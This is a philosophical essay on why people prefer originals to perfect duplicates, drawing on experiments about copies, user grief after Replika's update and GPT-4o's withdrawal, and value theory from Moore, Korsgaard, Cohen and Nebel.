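Their answers depended on the details of the story, though. Across the versions with a living original and those with a dead one, 33 per cent chose the copy when the story described waking up in its body and remembering having just been in the old one, compared with 6 per cent when it didn't. In a further experiment with 176 people, the share who chose the copy fell from 32 to 16 per cent when the scientists in the story brought the original back to life.

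The philosopher Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory helps explain this pattern. On his view, a later person can be the same as an earlier one only if they continue that person more closely than any rival does. A living original is a stronger rival to a copy than a dead original is. If two candidates tie, Nozick thinks neither is the original person.

Many people disagree with him about ties. In one story, a teleporter destroys a man called Derek and builds two identical copies of him in different places. Weaver and Turri found that 70 per cent of people thought Derek was in both places. De Freitas and Rips got the same answer from 62 per cent, but when they asked who could get into bed with Derek's wife, 57 per cent said both copies. De Freitas and Rips think the drop shows that people hesitate once they consider the practical consequences. But a five-point gap between groups of about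 135 people could easily arise by chance in a simple comparison, and participants may have taken "can" to mean "is able to". More convincingly, only 26 per cent of people who imagined being in two places said they had pictured two streams of consciousness at once.

Woike and colleagues gave 1,525 people stories in which a person splits into two people who are not exactly alike. Most participants relied on memory, personality and other psychological features to decide who was the original, and gave some weight to the body and social relationships. Many identified both as the original person.

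People therefore favour the original most clearly when it still exists beside the copy, as it does in most choices between an original and a duplicate. But participants in these experiments judged who someone is, not whom a wife or friend would want back.

### Replika after the update

Unlike a cloned pet, an updated AI companion is supposedly the same companion as before. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied users of Replika, an American app whose chatbots can act as friends, partners or spouses. In February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role play for users everywhere, without warning. Chatbots that had flirted back now replied, "let's change the subject". In late March, the company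 let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 after it, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts did not rise like this in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update. Posts mentioning mental health problems increased from 4 to 63 but remained under 1 per cent of the total.

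The researchers also read 100 of the posts their software had classified as sad. Sixty connected the sadness with changes in the user's Replika, and 40 with its total loss. Some users were also dissatisfied customers, and posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. People who post about their companions on Reddit are probably more attached than most, so these figures don't show how the average user felt.

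To test what causes such reactions, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. When the companion became cold and lost interest in the user, mourning averaged 51 out of 100, compared with 8 when nothing changed. Mourning fell to 39 if users could go back to the original companion.

Another experiment, with 302 users, included changes that made the companion more capable. The table shows the average ratings out of 100.

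| Imagined update | Feeling that the companion's identity had changed | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Much better at language | 46 | 21 |
| Talks to 8,000 other users and loves 600 of them | 57 | 40 |

De Freitas and colleagues argue that users mourn because they think the original companion has gone. The middle row is a problem for this explanation, because better language made users much more likely to think the companion's identity had changed, but they mourned only slightly more. A change of identity doesn't seem to upset people much unless it also damages the relationship.

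### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI changed the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT from GPT-4o to GPT-5. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users protested under the hashtag #keep4o and called the newer models "cold", "robotic" and "soulless". OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, but in early 2026 it announced that developers would lose access to the model that February.

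Some users described the replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 as a bereavement. In comments that *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected, a Japanese user called the old model "a friend of my heart" and said they had cried all morning, and an English-speaking user compared its removal to losing a companion. Others complained that GPT-5 reasoned badly or contradicted itself.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the protest and found similarly mixed motives. Users had spent months learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it, and paying customers felt that OpenAI had taken away their right to choose. Some wrote as if they had lost a trusted colleague. A person can resent all this without thinking of the model as an individual, since people also resent losing useful tools.

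Distress after such changes extends beyond Replika and ChatGPT. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a study of 30 disruptions to AI companions on several platforms. Reddit users expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts immediately after the disruptions. Several of these reactions were worse when the relationship felt broken off and when users had little support with the transition.

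### An individual or a set of traits

Users may have mourned a particular companion or the warmth and humour it had lost. Philosophers draw the same distinction about love. The word "original" in users' posts doesn't settle which they mourned, because people say similar things about relatives who are still alive. De Freitas and colleagues cite research by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols in which changes to someone's morality or personality seemed to disrupt identity more than changes to memories or desires. People judged relatives with neurodegenerative diseases similarly. A daughter can grieve for the mother she used to know without believing that another woman has replaced her.

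The demand to bring back GPT-4o fits the idea that users were attached to its traits. A language model is a set of numbers that a company can copy exactly and run on many computers at once. Users who wanted GPT-4o back didn't ask for the computer that had run it, and any exact copy would presumably have satisfied them. But a user may also think of her companion as the one she talked with for months. A new chatbot with the same manner but no record of those conversations might not satisfy her, though that could be because it would know less about her and so behave differently.

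People mourned an imagined companion that loves 600 other people almost twice as much as one that had only become better at language, even though the first can be just as kind to the user as before. They seem to have wanted a companion that belonged to them, and belonging to someone is neither a personality trait nor a hidden essence.

One group in the experiment about coldness faced a choice that resembled the duplicate test. These users read that their companion thought and acted exactly as it had before the update, and that they could still go back to the original. Their mourning averaged 16, compared with 8 for users who read only that nothing had changed. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the offer made the first group suspect a hidden difference between the two versions. That group still mourned far less than the users whose companion had turned cold.

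## Does the preference for originals rest on a false belief?

A man may keep a dead friend's watch because he believes that something of the friend is still in it. If he is wrong, he seems to have less reason to refuse an exact copy. A debunking argument tries to undermine an attitude by showing that it comes from a mistake, and one against the preference for originals might go like this:

1. People prefer an original to a perfect duplicate because they believe that the original contains an essence that the duplicate lacks.
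2. No such essence exists.
3. A preference that depends on a false belief has no authority, meaning that it gives nobody a good reason to act on it.
4. People should therefore correct their preference for originals.

The premises have to be true of the same preference. If only some people prefer originals because they believe in an essence, the argument gives only those people a reason to change their preference. If the belief accounts for only part of someone's preference, correcting the belief should leave the rest.

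### Sorting preferences by the belief they need

We can find out which belief a preference depends on by asking what a person would have to learn to lose that preference. The table applies this question to objects from earlier experiments and markets.

| Preference | Belief that could explain it | What should end the preference |
|---|---|---|
| An admired celebrity's worn sweater over the same sweater sterilised | Something of the owner is in the wool | Learning that nothing passed into it |
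| A digital token over a free download of the same picture | The token is rare and other people will pay for it | A flood of new tokens or a ban on resale |
| A child's own blanket over a copy from a strange machine | The copy may not be exact | Proof that the two match |
| The Queen's goblet over a copy | The Queen owned this one | Learning that she never did |
| A moon rock over a copy | This one came from the Moon | Learning that it didn't |

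Only the belief about the wool is the kind of mistake the debunking argument depends on. A token buyer may misjudge the market, but that has nothing to do with essences. A child who doubts the machine is being sensible, and people who think a moon rock came from the Moon are right.

Researchers have also had trouble showing that people believe something of the owner remains in the wool. Newman and colleagues measured contagion by asking people about their wish for physical contact with the object, not whether they thought anything of the owner remained in it. Fedotova and Rozin separate contagion effects, such as avoiding a sweater that Hitler wore, from contagion beliefs, which are beliefs that contact has transferred an essence. Someone can show the effect without the belief, for example by refusing the sweater because wearing it would seem to signal approval of Hitler.

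Fedotova and Rozin also tested whether touching makes one object a better reminder of another, which would explain some contagion effects without any essence. They showed 194 people photographs of 24 pairs of objects, such as a teddy bear and a lemon, and asked them to count the edible ones. The two objects were twelve inches apart, two inches apart, just touching, or entangled, like a belt wrapped around a pineapple. The participants then saw one object from each pair and had to pick its partner from a list of ten. Out of six pairs of each type, they averaged 2.38 correct when the objects were far apart, 2.39 when they touched and 2.70 when they were entangled. Mere touch did not help people remember the pairs, so contagion through mere touch probably doesn't work by creating a stronger reminder. But a sweater wraps around its owner much as the belt wraps around the pineapple, and Fedotova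 and Rozin concede that many real cases of contagion involve more than mere touch.

Some preferences that seem to depend only on knowing an object's history may also rest on a belief in essence. Stavrova, Newman and colleagues (2016), in *Contamination without contact*, report that people think an object can inherit the essence of someone who designed it but never touched it. If so, a collector who says he cares only about who designed a chair may also believe that the chair contains some of the designer's essence.

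However, people can care about an object's history without believing in essences. Gelman suggests that essentialism develops when several general mental capacities combine, including attention to history and the assumption that events have causes. None of these capacities amounts to essentialism by itself. She says attention to history helps children decide who owns an object and what it is worth, and cites Hood and Bloom's copying-machine experiments as an example. On this account, a child can value the Queen's goblet more than its copy without believing that the metal holds anything of the Queen.

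Premise 1 is therefore too broad. It probably describes part of the appeal of a celebrity's unwashed sweater, and the participant who rejected a duplicate painting because it had "no soul" may have meant that literally. But it doesn't describe a buyer who hopes to resell, and it isn't needed to explain why people prefer a real moon rock.

### Identical particles

Premise 2 seems true for perfect duplicates. Since the two objects match physically, an essence that only the original had would have to be non-physical. A worn sweater may contain its owner's skin cells, but a perfect copy would contain cells exactly like them.

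Someone who wants the original could reply that the cells in the copy never belonged to the owner. Only the original is made of the atoms that were there when he wore it. In *Identity Isn't In Specific Atoms*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues that physics rules out this distinction. He asks whether an exact physical replica of a human being would be the same person, and answers that identity can't depend on particular atoms because there is no such thing as a particular atom.

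Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine two atoms of helium-4 in a balloon instantly trading places. In quantum mechanics, the atoms have no individual identities to exchange, so the swap produces the same configuration as before, not just a similar one. People tend instead to picture two tiny billiard balls, which would still be two different balls after the swap even if nobody could tell.

Collisions provide evidence that identical nuclei carry no hidden labels. Suppose two helium-4 nuclei collide and fly off at right angles to their original paths, one into each of two detectors. This could happen in two ways, depending on which nucleus reaches which detector. In quantum mechanics, each way has a number called an amplitude, here *a* and *b*. If hidden labels made the nuclei distinguishable, the probability of the result would be |*a*|² + |*b*|². For identical nuclei of this type, it is |*a*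 + *b*|². At right angles the two amplitudes are equal, so the first formula gives 2|*a*|² and the second gives 4|*a*|². Physicists observe the higher rate.

Yudkowsky also has an argument that doesn't depend on quantum mechanics. He imagines a world physically identical to ours in which every person's consciousness jumps to a random new brain every five minutes. Nobody there would notice or say anything different, since their brains and lips would do exactly what ours do. He concludes that whatever makes us say we continue through time must be physical, so it can't be something that could jump between brains without affecting them.

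The same reasoning applies to a blanket. If its essence made no physical difference, a girl would be just as convinced that her blanket had one whether it did or not, so her conviction would be no evidence for the essence. But her belief that she slept with the blanket for years is different, because sleeping with it for years caused her to believe it.

The best reply on behalf of originals is that an object's history consists of physical events, which happened whether or not atoms carry labels. One blanket lay on the girl's bed while a machine was assembling the other in a box. Two colliding nuclei can lose any separate past, but two blankets in separate places don't, because the chance that they have traded places is effectively zero. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made the related point that even if physics describes the whole universe with a single distribution of amplitudes, that distribution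 still contains differences, and the laws of physics keep track of them.

Yudkowsky's view of what connects a person's past and present is closer to this reply than his title suggests. He writes that there is "continuity of information, but not equality of parts", and tells readers to look for continuity in lawful causes and effects. This doesn't clearly favour an original, because a machine that scans a blanket and builds another also passes on information. The copy is therefore connected to the first blanket's past, though by a different route. We can learn from physics that the routes differ, but not whether anyone should care about the difference.

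The argument from identical particles therefore defeats one reason for preferring an original, that it contains the same individual atoms. Some people do seem to think this way. In Forstmann and Burgmer's experiments, it mattered to participants whether a machine had rebuilt a living being from its original molecules. But the argument doesn't apply to someone who wants a watch because his friend wore it.

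### Disowned and endorsed preferences

Premise 3 is plausible in simple cases. If someone drinks a tonic only because he thinks it cures coughs, and then finds out it is coloured water, he has no reason to keep drinking it. He would probably be glad to have found out.

But a preference can continue after the mistake that started it is corrected. A woman may first visit a chapel because a guidebook wrongly says that it is medieval. By the time she learns that it is Victorian, she has been going for years and has made friends in the congregation. The false belief explains why she first went, but not why she still prefers the chapel. Similarly, people may first have treasured relics out of superstition, but that doesn't discredit everyone who treasures an old object now. Premise 3 is plausible only if "depends on" means that the preference would disappear once the person corrected the belief.

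Some feelings persist even when the person holds no false belief. Many of Rozin's participants, for example, hesitated to drink harmless sugar water because of a cyanide label. *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition* calls this sort of behaviour acquiescence, which means recognising that an intuition is wrong and following it anyway. Many psychological models assume that people who detect an error will correct it, but the paper argues that they don't always do so. Its four studies used games and decisions such as blackjack and football coaching, so they don't show how often people acquiesce in choices about keepsakes.

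Suppose a pill could remove such feelings. A person who shudders at the cyanide label and laughs at herself for it would probably take the pill, or at least wouldn't mind losing the feeling. A man who wants a sweater only because his grandmother knitted it would probably refuse, because he would see losing the preference as losing part of what he cares about. Her feeling has little authority even by her own standards, but the debunking argument doesn't show that anything is wrong with his preference.

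The reasons people give on reflection aren't always reliable, though. Someone may cite an object's history to explain a feeling that really comes from contagion, because history is a more respectable reason than magic. If the grandson says he cares only about who knitted the sweater but loses interest in it after it has been dry-cleaned, his explanation is at best incomplete.

### A bias or a defensible response?

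Gelman calls essentialism a cognitive bias but also a "double-edged sword". It encourages children to look past misleading appearances and search for hidden structure, which she connects with the impulse to do science. It also contributes to stereotyping and to mistakes about biology. Most Americans, for example, agree with the false statement that two people of the same race are always more genetically similar than two people of different races. Children and adults also greatly underestimate how much the members of a species vary, which makes natural selection harder to understand.

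These are mistakes about categories. A man who wants his friend's own watch isn't claiming that all watches, or all friends, share a hidden nature. Gelman's criticism would apply to him more directly if he thought that wearing the watch would give him his friend's courage. Calling essentialism a bias therefore doesn't by itself show that preferring an original is a mistake.

Liao and colleagues argue that, at least in art, even the effects of contagion are not "unambiguously irrational". They draw on the philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer, who argues that encountering the real thing is an aesthetic experience rooted in the sense of touch. On her account, contagion may involve two ordinary features of the mind, that knowledge can change how people perceive something and that some emotions attach to an individual and don't transfer to an equivalent. Love is one such emotion, and a mother who won't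 exchange her son for his identical twin isn't confused.

The comparison with love shows that refusing a duplicate is not automatically irrational. It doesn't show that a painting deserves the same kind of loyalty as a person, which a critic would dispute. It also doesn't justify the preference of someone who really believes that an artist's soul has entered the canvas. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their surveys didn't test whether valuing authenticity is rational. They say that critics who consider the effect irrational need to explain it, but a psychologist could explain the effect without settling whether it is rational. A response isn't justified just because it is common, since most people see the same optical illusions.

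### Correcting the belief and measuring what is left

An experiment could show how much of the preference depends on a belief in essence. Researchers would offer people a choice between an admired person's possession and an exact duplicate. They would clean both objects, let participants compare them, and forbid resale. That would reduce the influence of dirt, doubts about the copy and money. They would then assign participants at random to one of three groups:

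- One group would learn that nothing of the owner has passed into the object.
- Another would learn that the admired person never owned it.
- A third would read something irrelevant.

Before choosing, everyone would say whether the original contains anything that the duplicate lacks, and how sure they are. This check is needed because people who are told that nothing was transferred may not believe it. But researchers couldn't just exclude everyone who still believed in a transfer, because people who accept the correction easily may have cared less about the object from the start. Researchers should therefore measure belief and preference both before and after the correction.

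If people prefer an original only because they believe an admired owner passed some essence on to it, they should become indifferent between it and a duplicate once they stop believing this. If they prefer it because of its history, the preference should survive that change in belief but disappear when they learn that the admired person never owned the object. If the preference weakens but doesn't disappear when they stop believing in the transfer, that would suggest that both matter.

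Attitudes can outlast the beliefs that produced them, which complicates the question. The magazine Commonweal describes an experiment in which a researcher named Bullock showed volunteers a misleading advertisement about John Roberts, a Supreme Court nominee. Disapproval of Roberts among Democrats rose from 56 to 80 per cent. After they saw a refutation and heard that the group behind the advertisement had withdrawn it, disapproval fell only to 72 per cent. Some may not have believed the refutation, but others may have kept the dislike after giving up the belief.

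A preference that remains after a correction might therefore be a leftover of the same kind. To estimate how large such leftovers are, researchers could test an object whose appeal rests entirely on a false claim. For instance, they could tell people that an ordinary scarf contains a self-heating fibre and then admit that it doesn't. If people still preferred the scarf to an identical one, the size of that preference would indicate how much preference lingering attitudes alone can produce.

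No published study seems to have combined all these steps. Sterilising a celebrity's sweater doesn't correct the belief of people who think an essence survives cleaning. Participants in experiments with copying machines are told the copy is exact, but usually aren't asked whether they think it lacks something non-physical.

The closest study concerns disgust. Kim and Kim (2011), in *A proximity effect in adults' contamination intuitions*, asked 30 students to read two stories, each about three coworkers. In one, a man rests outside an abandoned building, unaware that a coworker is torturing and killing people inside. The third coworker never comes near the building. In the other story, a passenger on a plane is sick into a bag while one coworker sleeps in the row behind him and another sits far away. The students then rated, on a scale from −100 to +100, how pleasant it would be to wear each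 person's washed sweater or bite each person's washed apple.

The students rated the nearby coworker's things 32 points lower than the distant coworker's. Ten other students, asked only about contact, all agreed that no particles from the murder or the vomit could have reached either coworker's things. In a second study, Kim and Kim told 40 new students, just before each rating, that no contaminating particles had ever touched the object. The gap shrank to 16 points but remained highly significant. The reduction narrowly missed statistical significance, so the statement's true effect may have been smaller than 16 points.

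The statement had even less effect on ratings of the killer's sweater and the sick passenger's apple. Without the statement, students rated these an average of 77 points below the distant coworker's things, and with it, 74 points below. This, however, isn't strong evidence that their aversion was independent of belief. The statement ruled out blood and vomit on the objects, but students could still think that something other than particles had passed from the killer into the sweater he had worn. Kim and Kim also didn't check whether the students in the second study believed what they had read.

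People may also react differently to things they treasure. Kim and Kim describe an experiment by Mishra and colleagues on a positive version of the effect. When people knew that one mug in a group contained a gift coupon, they preferred to choose from mugs standing an inch apart rather than ten inches apart, as if the good luck could spread. But they weren't choosing between an original and a copy.

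Kim and Kim think their students knew the objects were clean but had an intuitive aversion that this knowledge didn't remove. If so, many of them might have disowned the remaining 16 points had anyone asked. A preference for an original could survive a corrected belief for the same reason, so researchers would also have to ask participants whether they endorse any preference that remains.

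## Can an object's history make it valuable for its own sake?

If a man wants a dead friend's watch only because his friend wore it, correcting any false beliefs he has about essences won't stop him wanting it. A critic might still say that the fact that his friend wore the watch is no reason to value it. The critic has support from a long-standing view in moral philosophy that history can't make anything valuable for its own sake.

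### Moore's assumption and Korsgaard's two distinctions

A ten-dollar note is valuable for what it can buy, but most people think pleasure is good whatever it leads to. Philosophers say that pleasure has final value, or value for its own sake. The English philosopher G. E. Moore thought that final value depends only on a thing's intrinsic properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), he advised people to look for it by imagining the thing existing in complete isolation. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, note that for Moore anything exactly like a valuable thing must be valuable to the same degree. A perfect duplicate of the watch would then have the same final value as the original. The original could be worth more only as a means, for example if it could be sold for more.

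Korsgaard (1983) argued in *Two distinctions in goodness* that philosophers often confuse two distinctions. One is between final value, which a thing has for its own sake, and instrumental value, which it has as a means to something else. The other is between intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic value, which it gets from some other source. If these distinctions are separate, a thing could be valuable for its own sake because of its relations or history, and so have extrinsic final value. Korsgaard's examples include mink coats and beautifully enamelled frying pans, which people value partly for their own sakes, but only if they are useful.

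A frying pan doesn't help the case for originals, since a duplicate would be just as useful and beautiful. Korsgaard reasons that an object's final value can come from outside it, because people's interest in the object gives it value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that people might be interested in a pan entirely for its colours, and then any pan with the same colours would deserve the same interest. Similarly, people invented the rules of chess, but whether a particular move is legal depends on the position on the board. To know whether a duplicate is equally valuable, we have to ask which features people value the original for.

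Some objects seem valuable because of their history. In *Rethinking intrinsic value*, Kagan (1998) suggested that the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be valuable for its own sake. A perfect duplicate would write just as well but would not share the pen's history. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's main example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, and they add Napoleon's hat and a gun from the battle of Verdun.

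### Is the dress only a means, or only part of a fact?

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that a wish to feel connected to Diana may explain how someone came to value her dress without making the dress only a means to that feeling. They compare the dress to a wilderness that people value because no human has touched it. We could still value such a place even if we could never visit it, so we can't be valuing it only as a way of getting in touch with something. This argument is stronger for the wilderness than for the dress, because many people who want the dress do want to see or hold it.

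The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) accepts that people can value a memento for its connection to someone, and not as a means to anything else. But it raises the question of whether they act on the memento's behalf. A man who saves his friend's watch from a fire is presumably acting out of love for his friend; he isn't doing it for the watch's benefit. This seems right about watches, but it doesn't make a copy as good as the original, because the friend never wore the copy.

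Other philosophers hold that only facts, or states of affairs, can have final value. On their view, the value belongs to the fact that the dress Diana wore still exists. Diana is part of that fact, so the fact's value could depend entirely on its internal features, as Moore's view requires.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this gets the explanation backwards. If it is good that the dress exists, that is because the dress is valuable. They also point out that it is hard to say which fact has the value. It might be the fact that the dress exists, that it continues to exist, or that nobody has destroyed it on purpose. Someone can treasure the dress and want a museum to preserve it without thinking that the world is better for containing it.

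The view that facts about an object, rather than the object itself, are valuable for their own sake rests mainly on the theory that to be valuable is to be worth preferring. Preferences seem to concern states of affairs. For instance, someone who prefers an apple to an orange prefers having or eating the apple. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that preferring is only one fitting response to value. People also cherish, protect and respect things, and someone who cherishes a dress cherishes the dress itself.

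This dispute matters little to the choice between an original and a duplicate. Even if only facts have final value, such as the fact that the dress Diana wore still exists, a copy can't take the dress's place, because Diana never wore the copy. On either view, the original is special because of something that happened to it, and nobody has to believe that anything of Diana remains in the cloth.

### Cohen's defence of existing things

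The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, makes the bolder claim that people have a reason to keep valuable things as well as to value them. He defends a bias towards keeping them even when something more valuable could replace them. Suppose a museum could make a slightly better statue by destroying a fine one. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's view that anyone who did this happily would be treating the first statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value", which means caring about its beauty but not about the statue itself.

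Cohen distinguished valuing something for its own sake from valuing it because of its special relation to oneself. Quigley notes in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024) that Cohen's example of the second was his favourite pencil eraser, which he didn't think was especially valuable. Cohen also thought people should accept some things as given instead of always trying to improve them.

Cohen's principle is in one way stronger than a preference for originals over perfect duplicates, since it can favour a statue over a better one. But it favours things that already exist, whether or not they are originals. Once a machine has copied a statue, the principle gives people a reason to keep both. The second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* is lost. Nebel imagines that scholars found a fake of it by the medieval philosopher Averroes, and could recover Aristotle's text only by destroying the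 fake. Cohen's principle supports keeping the fake, but Nebel thinks our loyalty should be to the original. To explain that loyalty, we have to appeal to who wrote the book.

Nebel also doubts that caring about a particular thing always gives us a reason to preserve it. He doesn't think we have reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, even if we could. Suppose you lose one of Diana's dresses while acquiring another that was equally hers. He says it isn't obvious that you have more to regret than if the dresses had been valuable only as means, like banknotes. If he is right, an object's history can make it better than a copy without making it irreplaceable, because another object may have an equally good history.

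Quigley thinks we have reason to keep things because we are attached to them. People become attached to things by living with them, and losing those things hurts. He thinks a tendency to form such attachments is good, because someone who is always looking for improvements will probably be less content. Attachment explains why people want a lost thing back, which Cohen's principle doesn't. But it explains less well what would be wrong with secretly replacing the eraser with an exact copy, since its owner would feel no loss and be just as content. If the swap still wronged him, it must be for some reason other than the pain of losing something he was attached to.

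Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who want to maximise value can explain many such cases by counting historical significance as a source of final value. The replacement statue may look slightly better but be worth less overall because it lacks this significance, so keeping the old statue sacrifices no value. Sass adds that we may still have a stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than their value alone justifies.

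### The charge of status quo bias

Critics suspect that Cohen presented a psychological quirk as a principle. People choose an option more often when experimenters describe it as the status quo than when they describe the same options neutrally. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* calls this tendency irrational and argues that conservatism about value embodies it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) suspect something similar in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*.

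The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect status quo bias. If someone opposes raising human intelligence, we ask whether they would also oppose lowering it. If they would, they need to explain why the present level is best, perhaps by pointing to the drawbacks or risks of changing it. If they can't, we have some evidence that they prefer the present level merely because it is the present level.

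Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, agrees that Cohen's principle supports status quo bias but denies that the bias is always irrational. Sometimes changing the status quo would destroy something valuable. If Cohen is right, that loss is a reason against the change, and we have this reason only because the valuable thing already exists. The reason doesn't apply to every existing practice. For example, Nebel imagines a genie offering to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to refuse just because people drive on the left now.

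Nebel acknowledges that this answer depends on Cohen's principle, for which he gives no new argument. A critic who sees nothing wrong with replacing a statue with a slightly better one has no reason to accept the principle.

The preference for originals is less vulnerable than Cohen's principle to the charge of status quo bias. Nebel suggests that a preference probably shows this bias if the person would lose it on learning that the preferred outcome wasn't the status quo. Bidders for John F. Kennedy's cutlery don't own it yet, and the participants who valued a moon rock above its copy owned neither, so they can't have been favouring what they already had. A child with a blanket is harder to assess, because the original is also the one she has at home. Suppose her parents told her that they had secretly swapped it for a copy a month ago, and offered her the original back. Status quo bias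 would lead her to keep the copy, whereas caring about her blanket's history would lead her to take the original.

### Love and trading up

Love is the most familiar case of caring about an individual whom nobody else can replace. Nebel uses the example of the Book of Job, in which God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives Job ten more children. Job has reason to regret losing his first children, however wonderful the later ones are.

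If love is only a response to someone's qualities, such regret is hard to explain. In Plato's *Symposium*, as Nebel recounts, Diotima claims that all beautiful people share a single beauty, and that we should love this beauty and not the people who have it. Similarly, suppose a woman loves her husband only for his kindness and humour. She would seem to have a reason to leave him for anyone kinder and funnier. Philosophers call this trading up. She would also have no reason to refuse a perfect duplicate of him.

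In *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), Niko Kolodny proposed that to love someone is to value both that person and one's relationship with them, and to treat the relationship as a reason for doing so. A marriage or friendship partly consists of a shared history. If a woman raised children with her husband, she doesn't share that history with a funnier man or with a duplicate of her husband. Christopher Grau's *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* (2004), which discusses attachments to animals as well as people, concluded that irreplaceable individuals have final value, or value for their own sake, that depends on extrinsic properties. This would explain why an owner might refuse to exchange a dog for its clone even if the two behaved identically.

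The shared-history account also has difficulties. People sometimes fall in love before they have much history together. A partner's qualities still matter once a relationship has begun. Replika users mourned when their companions turned cold, even though their shared history hadn't changed, and a wife may reasonably leave a husband who has become cruel. A plausible compromise is that qualities help start love and can help end it, while shared history explains why love doesn't transfer to someone else with similar qualities.

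Kolodny's theory gives the wife a reason to value her relationship with her husband, but she also needs a theory of personal identity to know which man is her husband. A perfect duplicate of him would seem to remember the wedding. If the duplicate isn't the man who was there, his memories of it are false and he has no past with her. But someone who thinks a person can survive as a copy might say that he did marry her.

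Quigley offers a different reason not to trade up, which is that constant striving is bad for contentment. He says people should love their spouses as they are instead of being ready to leave whenever someone similar but better appears, and that much of the benefit comes from not making the comparison at all. This is sensible advice about trading up, but it has little to do with duplicates, since a person might be just as content with an exact duplicate.

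### Do people enjoy a relic's genuineness?

Few people have a personal relationship with a relic, so love can't explain most of its appeal. The philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer cites a 2009 exhibition for the two-hundredth anniversary of Lincoln's birth. People queued at the Library of Congress to see the original draft of the Gettysburg Address, but not when the library displayed a facsimile that looked the same to the naked eye. Korsmeyer describes "a shiver, a thrill" that people feel in the presence of the real thing. She argues that they are responding to the object's genuineness, which she considers an aesthetic property even though nobody can see it.

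She thinks this explains private keepsakes and natural objects too. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, Harriet Smith secretly keeps a pencil stub that Mr Elton used and threw away. After a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, many people searched for fragments because they wanted to hold something from outer space.

Windsor, in *There is no aesthetic experience of the genuine*, accepts that people have these experiences but denies that genuineness explains them. Any object can be genuine under one description and not under another. The facsimile of the Gettysburg Address, for example, is a genuine facsimile but not the genuine Address. To call an object genuine is to say that somebody has identified it correctly, but visitors want to see the original because Lincoln wrote on it, not because somebody has identified it correctly. Being genuine doesn't make a thing valuable either, since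 worthless things can also be genuine.

Korsmeyer could reply that "genuine" is shorthand for having a history that matters. Windsor finds this uninformative. The pencil stub belonged to Mr Elton, the meteorite came from space and Lincoln wrote the Address. The word "genuine" doesn't describe anything these facts have in common, so each fact has to explain its object's appeal by itself.

The objection does not undermine the preference for originals. If people value the manuscript of the Address because Lincoln wrote it, a facsimile is still no substitute. But the thrill is poor evidence of an original's value, because a visitor who mistook the facsimile for the original would presumably feel it too. Windsor suggests that imagination may explain the sense of being in touch with the past, and a convincing copy could help someone imagine Lincoln at his desk until she learned it was fake. The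 feeling depends on her believing that Lincoln wrote the document, but she has this reason to prefer it only if he did.

### Restored landscapes

In *Faking Nature* (1982), Robert Elliot extended the comparison between originals and fakes to landscapes. He was arguing against the claim that people may destroy a wild area if they later recreate something equally valuable. He compared a restored landscape to a forged painting, since both may look exactly right but lack the origin that people valued. For a wild area, that origin is natural.

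The comparison is most convincing for untouched wilderness. If people value a forest because no human has shaped it, restoring it can't bring back that value, since restoration also shapes it. Even an atom-for-atom replica would be made by people. But if people value a forest for its birds and clean water, a good restoration could bring back most of what they cared about. *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness* (Green, 1996) applies Korsgaard's two distinctions to debates about nature. In those terms, a forest that is valuable for its own sake because nobody has touched it has extrinsic final value. Environmentalists, however, often call the value of nature "intrinsic".

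Restoring a forest also need not involve deception, as forgery does. Van Meegeren deceived people about who had painted *Emmaus*, but a sign can tell visitors that volunteers replanted the trees. A forgery also credits an achievement to the wrong artist, whereas a wild forest isn't any artist's achievement. Elliot can accept these differences because his argument requires only that origin can matter when appearance is the same. Someone who denies this about paintings is unlikely to accept it about forests.

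### Which histories matter, and how much

Every object has a history, including a copy, but people don't value an object for every part of its history. Someone delivered Diana's dress, for example, but nobody treasures it for that. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman raised a similar worry about a rare stamp. If rarity can make the stamp valuable for its own sake, why can't its usefulness for sending letters? Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this a fair worry and don't try to answer it, but they point out that intrinsic properties raise the same problem. Someone who values a painting for its harmony also has to explain why its harmony matters and its weight doesn't.

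A preference for the original can be irrational even if the belief about its history is true. Nebel discusses a character, invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wants to avoid pain on every day except future Tuesdays. He would rather have hours of agony next Tuesday than five minutes of slight pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, yet his preference seems irrational, because nothing about Tuesday makes the pain matter less. A critic could similarly grant that Diana wore the dress but deny that this makes it worth more than a copy.

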